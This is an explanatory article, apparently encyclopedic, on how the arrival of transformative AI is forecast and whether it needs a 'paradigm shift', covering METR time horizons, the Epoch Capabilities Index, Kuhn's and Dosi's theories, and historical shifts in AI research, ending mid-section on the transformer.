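# Paradigm Shifts in Forecasts of Transformative AI

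## Transformative AI and how its arrival is forecast

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined the term in 2016, and forecasters have since tried to predict when it will arrive. Their forecasts, called timelines, are usually probability distributions over years rather than single dates. Much of the argument about timelines is over whether AI can become transformative through steady improvement of present methods or needs a "new paradigm", a phrase that covers several different claims.

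### What would count as arrival

Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its consequences, which some forecasters measure as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is instead defined by ability, as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, adopts this as its main definition of AGI. It also lists several rival definitions, some of which compare AI with the typical worker and some with the best human experts.

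AGI may not be transformative when it arrives. A company might build it and keep it in-house for legal or strategic reasons, and little would change outside the company. Even if AGI is released openly, its economic effects may take a long time to appear. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after electricity was first used. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

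Forecasts can shift by decades depending on how the target is defined. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for a 50% chance of this was 2047. For "full automation of labour", when all occupations are fully automatable, it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of this 69-year gap to the time that economic deployment takes. That explanation is doubtful, because "automatable" refers to what machines could do, and machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job. It seems more likely that many respondents had no settled view and that the wording influenced their answers.

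### Four kinds of forecast

In an expert survey, AI researchers give an arrival year, or a probability for a given year, and the organisers report the median. The respondents know the technical work firsthand, but none has a track record of predicting AGI, and a small collection of past predictions is weak evidence of a tendency to place it 15 to 25 years away whatever the current date. Respondents may also differ on whether progress will be continuous. One may be extending a curve while another is waiting for a breakthrough, and readers can't tell from the median how many took each approach.

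Crowd forecasts pool the estimates of many volunteers or traders. Platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold reward accuracy through scoring rules or market prices, and their users often revise their forecasts soon after a major model release. In early 2026 the Metaculus median for AGI was about 2033. This is much earlier than the survey date, partly because platforms need criteria that someone can check, and such criteria tend to set a lower bar. The crowd's good record comes from questions that resolve soon, so relying on it here assumes that skill at ordinary questions carries over to an event without precedent. Each forecaster again decides privately whether to expect a break in continuity, but the pooled forecast can at least move quickly once a break has happened.

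Computation-based models forecast AI from its inputs (chip prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms), which forecasters assume follow smooth trends. The best-known example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, used estimates of the human brain's computing capacity as a guide to how much computation AGI would need, projected when that much would be available, and arrived at a median of about 2050. AI's abilities may still change abruptly under these models, since a steady rise in computation can cross a threshold. The models are weakest in estimating that threshold, because estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude and modest changes to the biological assumptions shift the forecast date by decades.

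Computation looks like a sensible thing to track because of the record of scaling, which means improving models by using more computation and data with largely unchanged methods. Developers have increased the computation they use to train leading models roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Over that time, the models' prediction error, or loss, has fallen along the power law L = a·C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the computation, and a and b are constants. Doubling C therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−b), whatever the starting value of C. This relationship has held over several orders of magnitude, but it remains unclear how a given prediction error translates into general ability.

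Trend extrapolation fits a line to the past values of a measure and extends it. It either leaves out the inputs to AI progress or treats them as another trend to extend. Two research organisations, Epoch AI and METR, supply many of the measures. The method assumes that trends continue, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. It also needs a measure that does not reach a ceiling. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, accuracy rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, with human experts at around 90%. After that, the test could register little further progress, however fast models were improving.

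### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks (standard tests for AI) stop measuring progress once models score near the top, so Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale. Suppose one model has taken only old, easy benchmarks and another only new, hard ones. Their raw scores are not comparable. But if some other models have taken both kinds, their results show how much harder the new benchmarks are, which makes it possible to place all the models on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the regularly updated version.

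The formula comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which governs how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model with C equal to D should score 50%. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. For a model with a capability of 150, the formula predicts a score of 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A statistical fit finds the values of C, D and α that together best fit all the observed scores, and each model's C is its ECI.

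Epoch AI fits ECI without release dates or computation figures, so a linear trend in ECI over time is a finding rather than an assumption. The scale is set arbitrarily by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 (March 2023) at 126 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) at 162.

Ho and colleagues grant that a single number cannot really capture what a model can do. In their data, Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection in *General capability*, arguing that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, one on which a step of one unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for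 heat. Epoch AI's *FAQ*, by contrast, says that in theory ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The formula itself guarantees only that equal steps in score are equal steps in test performance. On a benchmark with slope 0.08, for example, ten more points multiply the ratio of marks won to marks lost by e^0.8, about 2.2, from any starting point. If these are not also equal steps in ability, the scale creates some apparent jumps and accelerations in AI progress and hides some real ones.

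### The time horizon

METR's measure has a unit that is easier to picture. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take a person anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them, estimated the times for the rest, and ran each AI agent about eight times per task. For each agent they then fitted a curve:

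p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In this formula, p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is one half. The horizon is therefore the task length, measured in human working time, at which the agent has a 50% chance of success.

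METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's success rate at 50% for tasks of about 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, reports METR's figure of 80% success at 25 minutes. These two points determine the curve. Success of 80% means odds of four to one, so β(log 137 − log 25) = log 4, which makes β about 0.8 in natural logarithms. The curve then predicts success on roughly two-thirds of one-hour tasks and a little over a quarter of eight-hour ones.

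The number measures how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The even odds of success on two-hour tasks are an average across tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, who can be much slower than someone familiar with the work. When Kwa and colleagues looked at repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

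The estimates also depend on which tasks are included. After METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, with a confidence interval from 117 to 480. By May 2026 METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable because the suite had too few long tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continued for some capabilities, but models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Agents also seem to perform worse on everyday research work than on the suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of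 the company's own research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, which would put their horizon on that kind of work at perhaps three hours.

### Why the charts use a logarithmic scale

Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. This is a 3,300-fold increase, or between eleven and twelve doublings. On a linear axis tall enough to show o3, nearly all the earlier models sit close to zero and the curve appears to take off at the end. Steady exponential growth looks this way on a linear axis no matter what date the plot ends.

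On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from one minute to two minutes is as long as the step from one hour to two hours. If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, after m months it is h₀·2^(m/d). Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log h = log h₀ + m/d, which is a straight line with slope 1/d. Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line and found a doubling time of 207 days. A model well above the line represents a jump in the horizon, and a lasting change in the slope means that the growth rate has changed.

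The date reached by extending the line depends on which period's growth rate a forecaster assumes will continue. A working month of 167 hours is about 6.5 doublings beyond o3. If each doubling takes 207 days, the trend reaches a working month at the end of 2028, within the range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 that Kwa and colleagues gave. If each takes 131 days, METR's later estimate for models released since 2023, the trend reaches it in August 2027.

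Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A steep stretch on the chart could reflect fast progress or a range of task lengths over which difficulty rises little.

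The ECI can be plotted on a linear axis. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so a straight line on an ECI chart represents much the same growth as a straight line on a logarithmic chart of time horizons.

### Four questions inside "paradigm shift"

Sarma and colleagues use "paradigm shift advocates" for researchers who think that scaling present methods will not be enough for AGI. Their term concerns methods, but other people also speak of a "paradigm shift" when a trend turns upwards or when opinion about AI swings within a few months. These changes can happen separately. A laboratory may replace its methods and stay on the old trend line, a surge of spending may bend the line with the methods unchanged, and a popular product may change many minds without changing any benchmark scores. This leaves at least four questions,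 each requiring its own evidence.

- Did the method change? A paradigm is the shared model, problems and methods within which a research community or an industry works, and a paradigm shift in the strict sense is the replacement of one paradigm by another. The place to look is what researchers and engineers actually do.
- Did performance jump? A discontinuity is a single advance far above the past trend, measured in years of earlier progress gained at once. If the best ECI score had been rising by 6 points a year and a new model came out 12 points above the line, the jump would be worth two years.
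- Did the rate of progress change? A trend break is a lasting change in the slope, with or without a jump. One model cannot establish it, because the slope after the break only shows once several later models have come out.
- Did beliefs change? The evidence is in survey answers, market prices and investment. Beliefs can run ahead of the technology or trail it by years.

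## What a paradigm is in science and in technology

The idea that a field advances by replacing one paradigm with another comes from the history of science. Thomas Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, described a cycle in which settled research leads to crisis, then revolution, then settled research again. Economists and historians later adapted his ideas to technology, where success depends more on customers than on fellow researchers. Each version of the idea gives forecasters different warning signs, some much more useful than others.

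### Kuhn's cycle

In Kuhn's original sense, a paradigm is a scientific achievement, such as Newton's *Principia*, that a community takes as the model for its further work. The achievement is impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches, but it leaves many problems for them to solve. Kuhn calls the work that follows "normal science". Researchers measure the important facts more precisely, bring theory and observation closer together, and extend the theory to new cases. For instance, Newton's theory implied a universal gravitational constant, but for a century nobody built an apparatus that could measure it. Kuhn compares this work to solving puzzles, because researchers assume that a solution exists. When someone fails to find it, colleagues blame the researcher rather than the theory.

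An anomaly is a result that violates the paradigm's expectations, and most anomalies don't lead to a new paradigm. For sixty years Newton's theory predicted only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit nearest the earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mathematicians had applied the law wrongly, and the theory survived. Mercury's orbit also disagreed with Newton's theory, and explaining it did require a new theory, general relativity. But physicists had long set that anomaly aside, and it played no part in the crisis that led to relativity. Every paradigm always has unsolved problems, so a forecaster can't conclude much from finding one.

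An anomaly is more likely to cause a crisis if it conflicts with basic assumptions, blocks a practical use such as calendar-making, or goes unsolved for a very long time. More of the field's leading researchers then work on it. Each patches the theory in a different way, until they no longer agree on what the theory is. Chemists before Lavoisier explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, and by the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of this theory as chemists working on gases. Astronomers after Ptolemy spent centuries making his earth-centred system more complex much faster than they made it more accurate.

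Kuhn lists other symptoms, such as researchers being willing to try anything, complaining openly and starting to argue about philosophy. A few months before Werner Heisenberg's first paper on quantum mechanics, the physicist Wolfgang Pauli told a friend that he wished he were a movie comedian and had never heard of physics.

A crisis can end without a revolution. Sometimes researchers solve the problem within the old paradigm after all, and sometimes they leave the problem for a later generation with better tools. Kuhn argues that scientists do not give up a paradigm, however bad its anomalies, until they have another to replace it, since they would have no way of doing research without one. The people who invent the replacement are nearly always very young or new to the field.

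Revolutions also change the standards by which researchers judge theories. Kuhn calls two paradigms "incommensurable" when their supporters disagree about which problems a theory must solve and use the same words in different senses. Mass in Newton's physics is always conserved, for example, while mass in Einstein's can turn into energy. A new paradigm may also fail to explain things that the old one explained. The phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another, but Lavoisier's chemistry did not, and for much of the nineteenth century chemists did not treat such failures as a defect. Neither side can prove its case to the other, and Kuhn likens changing paradigms to a conversion, which may take a generation.

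### How many things "paradigm" meant

Kuhn used "paradigm" so loosely that Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic reader, counted at least 22 senses. In a 1969 postscript, he attributed most of these to inconsistent style and kept two. The broad one, which he renamed the "disciplinary matrix", covers everything that explains why a group of specialists agree: their formulas, models, values and standard worked examples. The narrow one covers only the worked examples, or "exemplars". Physics students can recite f = ma long before they can use it. They learn to use it by working through problems about falling bodies and pendulums until they can see a new problem as another case of the same kind.

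The postscript also counts small changes as revolutions, including ones that involve fewer than 25 people and go unnoticed outside their specialty. By that standard AI research probably has paradigm shifts often, and the claim that AGI "needs a new paradigm" conveys little unless the speaker explains which community would have to give up which commitments.

### Signs of crisis, but no dates

One of Kuhn's remarks looks like a forecasting rule. He discusses at length the crises that preceded the theories of Copernicus, Lavoisier and Einstein. He says that, except in the case of Copernicus, the old theory broke down and versions of it multiplied no more than a decade or two before the new theory appeared.

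Kuhn's rule that crisis precedes revolution is hard to use for forecasting because the timing varies so much in his own examples. Lavoisier deposited a sealed note with the French Academy in 1772, less than a year after the first thorough study of how the phlogiston theory dealt with changes in weight. Thomas Young published his wave theory of light when the crisis in optics was barely noticeable. Relativity took much longer. Physicists began trying to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, soon after 1815. Their failure caused no crisis until the 1890s, and Einstein published his theory in 1905. A forecaster would have waited about ninety years counting from the anomaly, or about fifteen counting from the crisis. In the postscript Kuhn concedes that crisis only usually precedes revolution, and that a new instrument or law from one specialty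 can cause a crisis in another.

The three main cases also have a selection problem. They all ended in revolution, so they show how long a crisis lasted when it ended that way. A forecaster in the middle of a crisis also needs to know how often crises end without a revolution, and Kuhn gives no count.

The existence of the right idea is also only a weak sign that a paradigm shift is coming. Aristarchus proposed a sun-centred system in the third century BC, about eighteen centuries before Copernicus. Astronomers had no reason to adopt it, because the earth-centred system was not yet facing serious problems.

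### Dosi's technological paradigms

In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, the economist Giovanni Dosi (1982) argues that technologies have paradigms much as sciences do. A technological paradigm is a pattern for solving a chosen set of technical problems with chosen scientific principles and materials. In the case of the microprocessor, the pattern is the chip itself, and the problems are to make it smaller and more powerful. Dosi calls progress along such lines a "technological trajectory". He offers this account as an alternative to two common explanations of innovation, that firms develop whatever the market demands and that science supplies new possibilities with little influence from economics.

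Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, explain why trajectories are fairly regular. Engineers in a field share ideas about how to improve its products, and they search close to the techniques they already use. In aircraft, they make regular progress on measures such as speed, range, take-off weight and the load on the wings. Solving one problem also tends to create another. For example, a faster machine tool needs better cutting materials, which require changes to other parts of the machine. Prices influence where engineers search, but only within fairly narrow limits set by the underlying knowledge. If this is right, a forecaster who understands the engineering can predict the direction of progress without knowing future prices.

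The theory is less useful for predicting when a trajectory will end. Cimoli and Dosi expect the regular pattern to break when the knowledge behind a technology changes radically, so a broken trend may be evidence of a new paradigm. But this evidence appears only once the new paradigm is affecting products, and a surge in spending can also change a trend.

In Dosi's account, economic and institutional forces select between paradigms. At first there may be no products to compare, so firms have to guess what will be feasible and profitable. Governments and armed forces may pay for alternatives that no firm would fund alone. Later, the market selects among actual products. Cimoli and Dosi add that a lasting change in prices or demand can irreversibly change which paradigm is selected, if an alternative exists. Other economists have since extended the concept of a paradigm to whole economies.

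### When the test is performance and profit

Kuhn held that science has no higher authority than the agreement of the researchers concerned. But a technology has customers, who needn't understand or care how it works, so crisis matters much less in technology than in science. A perfectly good product can lose its market because a rival is cheaper, even if no engineer has run into an anomaly.

Scientists in a mature field usually settle on one paradigm, but old and new technologies can coexist because customers have different needs. Propellers still drive many slower aircraft decades after jets took over long-distance travel.

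Finally, someone has to fund a new technology while it is still worse than the old one. A few enthusiasts could sustain Copernicus's system because working on it took little more than their time. Developing an experimental engine also requires workshops, materials and staff. Funding for an unprofitable alternative is therefore an early sign of a possible paradigm shift, with no real counterpart in Kuhn's account, though many well-funded alternatives fail.

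### Presumptive anomaly and the turbojet

In *The origins of the turbojet revolution*, the historian Edward Constant (1980) identified what he called a "presumptive anomaly", which can appear before anything has gone wrong. It arises when scientific theory indicates that a technology that works well now will fail or work badly under future conditions, or that a radically different one would do much better.

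His example is the replacement of the piston engine and propeller. In the late 1920s propeller aircraft worked well and were getting faster. Aerodynamic theory suggested that streamlined aircraft could go faster still, perhaps close to the speed of sound. The propeller would then become an obstacle, because its tips move forward with the aircraft while also going round:

tip speed = √(V² + (πnD)²)

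Here V is the aircraft's speed, n is the number of turns per second and D is the propeller's diameter. If a three-metre propeller turns 25 times a second, its tips move at 256 metres per second when the aircraft flies at 100 metres per second (360 km/h), and at 309 metres per second when it flies at 200 metres per second (720 km/h). Sound travels at about 300 metres per second at an altitude of 10 kilometres, so the faster aircraft's propeller tips are supersonic at that height, and shock waves waste much of the engine's power. A slower or smaller propeller lets the aircraft fly faster before this happens, but makes it harder to use the power of a large engine.

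Theory also pointed to a replacement, the gas turbine. The idea was old, and the Norwegian engineer Ægidius Elling had run a self-sustaining one in 1903. In 1921 Maxime Guillaume filed a patent for a turbojet to power aircraft, but nobody could build a good enough compressor. Much like Aristarchus, he had the right idea too early. The theory of the components advanced in 1926, when Alan Griffith published an aerodynamic theory of turbine design, which suggested that much more efficient compressors and turbines were possible. Frank Whittle, then a Royal Air Force cadet, proposed his first ideas for jet propulsion in 1928. In August 1939 an engine by the German physicist Hans von Ohain powered the first turbojet flight.

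In April 1939 a piston-engined Messerschmitt set a speed record of 755 km/h, which no other piston-engined aircraft beat for thirty years. The first jet was slower, so speed records that summer gave little reason to expect jets to overtake piston engines. But someone following aerodynamic theory could have seen the problem, and the likely direction of the solution, about ten years earlier.

It would still have been hard to predict when the change would happen. The theory gives a speed at which propellers perform badly, and a forecaster has to extend the trend in aircraft speeds to estimate the year in which aircraft will reach it. The replacement may come earlier or later than that year, depending on how hard it is to build and who pays for it.

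The predicted limit may also be wrong. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers repeatedly expected optical lithography, which prints chip patterns with light, to stop working at feature sizes of around a micrometre or somewhat less. Chipmakers kept improving it and eventually printed features less than a tenth of that size. With the turbojet, the theory was right and the alternative worked. Historians have less reason to write books about cases where the theory was wrong or the alternative failed, so judging how reliable the sign is would require counting both the successes and the failures.

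### Advances that enhance or destroy competence

A paradigm shift may leave the same firms in charge or ruin them. Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson (1986), in *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments*, followed the cement, airline and minicomputer industries from their beginnings to 1980. They found long periods of small improvements, with an occasional breakthrough in between. (They called the breakthroughs "discontinuities", without measuring them in years of earlier progress.)

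A competence-enhancing breakthrough builds on what existing firms already know how to do, and a competence-destroying one makes that knowledge obsolete. In these industries, established firms introduced the competence-enhancing breakthroughs, which were followed by more stable conditions, while newcomers introduced the competence-destroying ones, which were followed by more turbulence.

An established firm can't always save itself by copying a rival. Cimoli and Dosi argue that much technical knowledge is tacit, held in people's skills and a company's routines. They compare it to cooking, where two cooks can get very different results from the same recipe. A firm with a rival's blueprints, and even the same equipment, might still perform much worse.

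The turbojet does not fit neatly into either category, because whether it destroyed competence depends on which skills one counts. Whittle and von Ohain came from outside the engine industry, and their invention made much expertise in pistons and propellers less valuable. But established engine makers such as Rolls-Royce had the engineers, machines and methods to turn jet designs into engines fit for service.

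If an analyst decides that a breakthrough destroyed competence because newcomers won, the finding that newcomers lead such breakthroughs is true by definition. To avoid this, the analyst would have to list the skills a new technology needs, and check which firms have them, before the outcome is known. That requires knowing what the new technology is, so the theory can help with forecasting only once a candidate has appeared.

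### What a forecaster can get from each theory

| Theory | That a shift will come | Its direction | Its date | Its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn: crisis and revolution | More likely once versions of the old theory multiply | Not until someone proposes a rival | No | No |
| Dosi: paradigm and trajectory | Only when an old trend breaks | Yes within a paradigm, hardly at all between paradigms | No | No |
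| Constant: presumptive anomaly | Yes, if the theoretical limit is real | Yes, if theory also supports an alternative | Roughly when the old technology will be in trouble | Partly, from the alternative's theoretical performance |
| Tushman and Anderson: competence | No | No | No | Only the upheaval among firms, once the new technology is known |

Constant's sign is the easiest to use because it can appear while the old technology is still improving, and anyone who understands the theory can check it. Kuhn's symptoms appear only after researchers start to struggle, and it takes judgement to tell a crisis from an ordinary series of hard problems.

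AI lacks a theory as firm as the aerodynamics of propellers. The scaling relationship between computation and prediction error is a curve fitted to past results. It implies that each further improvement will take more computation than the last, but it can't establish that some ability is out of reach. Identifying a presumptive anomaly for present AI methods would require an argument that they must fail at some task at any affordable scale, and preferably a reason to think another method would succeed.

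### When the new paradigm changes the measure

Forecasters usually extend measures that people already record, and people record what matters under the current paradigm. Because of incommensurability, these measures can fail to show a paradigm shift. A chart of the accuracy of planetary predictions would have shown no change when Copernicus published in 1543, because, as Kuhn points out, his system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's. The clear improvement came 84 years later, with Kepler's tables in 1627. A chart of how many properties of substances chemists could explain might even have shown Lavoisier's revolution as a decline.

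Aircraft engines show how a choice of measure can reverse a comparison. Engineers rate a piston engine by the power it delivers to its shaft. A turbojet has no propeller to turn, so they rate it by thrust. Thrust can be converted into propulsive power, but only for a particular flight speed:

propulsive power = thrust × speed

Suppose a piston engine delivers 600 kilowatts and its propeller converts 80% of this, or 480 kilowatts, into propulsive power. A turbojet with a constant thrust of 4 kilonewtons provides only 400 kilowatts at 100 metres per second. At 200 metres per second it provides 800 kilowatts, much more than the propeller does even if the propeller has lost no efficiency at that speed. A chart of shaft power would leave the turbojet out, and a chart of propulsive power at the ordinary speeds of the early 1930s would show it as a poor engine. A forecaster would have had to know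 already that high speed would matter to see the turbojet's promise.

Even a better measure of progress within a paradigm does not predict when another paradigm will replace it. Alexander and Nelson (1972) studied the history of aircraft turbine engines and concluded that no single performance figure could measure their progress. They estimated how designers traded one characteristic against another, and counted a shift in the whole trade-off curve as technical progress. By this measure, progress was fairly constant. But their data contained only turbine engines, so the trend excluded the change from pistons to jets and could not have been used to predict the replacement of turbines.

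Paradigms are probably easier to compare in technology than in science, because customers often want the same thing from very different products. An airline can compare propeller aircraft with jets by journey time and cost per passenger. Even in science, Kuhn came to treat the differences between paradigms as a problem of translation, which would make comparison difficult but not impossible.

AI forecasters could likewise prefer measures of what people ultimately want. METR's time horizon does not measure this directly, since agents attempt each task without learning from earlier ones. A method that let an AI system learn one job over many months might be very valuable to an employer but barely raise the system's time horizon. Economic growth would reflect the benefit whatever the method, but only after firms adopted such systems, which could take decades, as it did with electricity.

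## Which changes in AI research were changes of paradigm

Five changes in AI research could plausibly count as paradigm shifts: the move from hand-coded rules to learning from data, the turn to deep learning around 2012, the transformer in 2017, large pretrained models, and reasoning models in 2024. Kuhn's theory suggests asking, for each change, whether researchers took up different problems, used different methods, and judged success differently, and whether the skills of people already in the field lost their value.

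Kuhn's theory doesn't fit AI perfectly, because a type of machine-learning model is a tool rather than a theory about the world. But researchers who commit to one type of model behave much like Kuhn's normal scientists. Dotan and Milli (2019) observe in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that these researchers extend the model to problems where it does badly, and when it fails they may blame a shortage of data or computing power rather than the model.

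### From hand-coded rules to learning from data

Until the late 1980s, most leading AI researchers tried to write knowledge down explicitly. To build an expert system, the main commercial product of the period, programmers interviewed specialists and recorded what they knew as if-then rules. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system, because nobody had written a rule connecting those diseases to a patient's sex. In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Vasant Dhar (2024) calls the difficulty of recording knowledge this way the "knowledge engineering bottleneck". Extracting the rules could take years, and rules that made sense separately often produced unintended results when combined.

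*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the change to contests run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Each team's program transcribed recordings of speech that it had not encountered before, and the most accurate program won. In 1987 a hidden Markov model narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. Hidden Markov models are a statistical method from the 1960s that learns from recordings which sounds and words tend to follow one another, and linguists had dismissed the method as "dumb engineering". The next year, with five more teams competing, it won easily.

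This change passes all four tests. Researchers turned from the general problem of building a mind to narrower tasks such as speech recognition and translation, and replaced hand-written rules with statistics. They had judged programs by their theoretical interest or by demonstrations on toy puzzles, but now measured accuracy on new data. Skill in writing rules by hand was worth much less after grants became scarce and expert-system companies closed.

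There was also a crisis beforehand. By 1984, three years before the first contest, the prominent AI researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky were warning the public about the limits of expert systems. Their warnings were a sign that the old approach was in trouble, but did not indicate what would replace it.

A strict Kuhnian might still object to calling this a paradigm shift. Koch and Peterson describe early AI as a "protoscience" in which rival camps never agreed on problems or standards. If they are right, the contests helped give AI its first paradigm instead of replacing an earlier one.

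### The turn to deep learning

Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was an old idea by 2012. AlexNet, which won that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, had nearly the same design as LeNet, a network from 1989. The main difference was size. LeNet had about 10,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers, and AlexNet had 60 million, which its developers could train because they used graphics cards.

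The methods nevertheless changed a great deal for researchers who had been using other kinds of machine learning. They had to describe their data by hand before a program could learn from it, for example by recording inflammation or large spots on the liver in a medical scan. A deep network could learn useful features from the raw image.

Most of the problems stayed the same, and accuracy was still the main standard of success, but other standards became less important. Earlier papers had often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favoured methods that needed little data. Tables of top scores largely replaced those plots. Dotan and Milli argue that ImageNet also moved the field towards tests with plentiful data and computing power, the conditions in which deep learning does best. This resembles Kuhn's incommensurability, since adopting the new method partly meant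 adopting the test it was good at.

Researchers also argued over standards, as Kuhn said they do when paradigms compete. In 2017, while accepting an award for earlier work, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody could explain why it worked. Yann LeCun, who invented LeNet, replied that preferring methods with a good theory was like looking for lost keys under a street light.

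The evidence about skills is better here than for any other candidate. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences before 2013. They used a language model to score, from 0 to 100, how closely each researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones. From 2013, a score ten points higher was associated with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower. Before then, they detected no relationship. But researchers who stuck to their old subjects published slightly more papers.

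This penalty is small, but it may understate the loss. The main citation analysis covers only about half the researchers, because a similarity score requires papers from more than one year. Someone whose skills became so outdated that they stopped publishing at these conferences would disappear from the data. Bao and colleagues report that their conclusions still hold after checks for this kind of bias.

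Unlike expert systems, the methods that deep learning displaced were not in crisis. The main ones, support vector machines and Bayesian models, were working well, and most of the field considered deep networks impractical to train. But in 2009 Andrew Ng and his students published evidence that graphics cards could make training them much faster. Anyone who realised that this weakened the main practical objection to neural networks had about three years' notice of the shift.

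### How benchmarks helped one approach take over

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks, which had allowed rival methods to compete, later helped to organise the field around deep learning. Researchers needed top scores to publish in the best venues, and the safest way to get them was to make a small improvement to the current best method. After 2012 that method was usually a neural network. Making networks larger kept raising scores, which favoured companies such as Google and Facebook that had the data and computers to do it.

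Their evidence comes from 45 interviews, archives and 90,000 papers published at 14 AI venues between 1993 and 2018. They searched the papers for keywords associated with five approaches and estimated how fast researchers were publishing on each. Deep learning papers surged in 2013, while output on the other methods stayed roughly flat. Since the field was growing rapidly, the other methods' share of it shrank.

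This is good evidence that the field narrowed, but weaker evidence that benchmarks were the reason. Cheap graphics cards, large datasets and corporate money arrived at about the same time, and there is no comparable field without benchmarks to act as a control. Several families of methods had also coexisted for about 25 years under benchmarking. Koch and Peterson attribute this to limited computing power and to reviewers who still valued theory, so by their own account benchmarks alone were not enough to narrow the field. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a closely related study, describes benchmarks and deep learning as reinforcing each other, since benchmarks rewarded deep learning's accuracy and its opacity made it harder to judge in other ways.

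Benchmarks can also help an unpopular method gain acceptance. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls the stigma around deep learning and suggests that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept it. The 1987 and 2012 contests both gave early public evidence that a neglected method had overtaken the favoured ones. A forecaster could watch for similar results, but they appear only once the neglected method is already winning.

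### The transformer and the size of its effect

The transformer is a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Earlier language networks were mostly recurrent: they read text one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. A transformer relates each word in a passage directly to the others. Researchers applied it to existing problems, judged it by existing scores and trained it by much the same procedure. Specialists in recurrent networks lost some of their advantage, but most of what they knew about training neural networks was still useful. By the four tests, the transformer was a change of method within deep learning.

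It may still have improved efficiency more than any other invention of its time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated why training a language model to a given standard took so much less computation in 2023 than in 2012. An earlier estimate had put the improvement at 22,000-fold. They measured each invention's contribution by its compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs computation C to reach some level of performance and a new one needs C/f, the gain is f.

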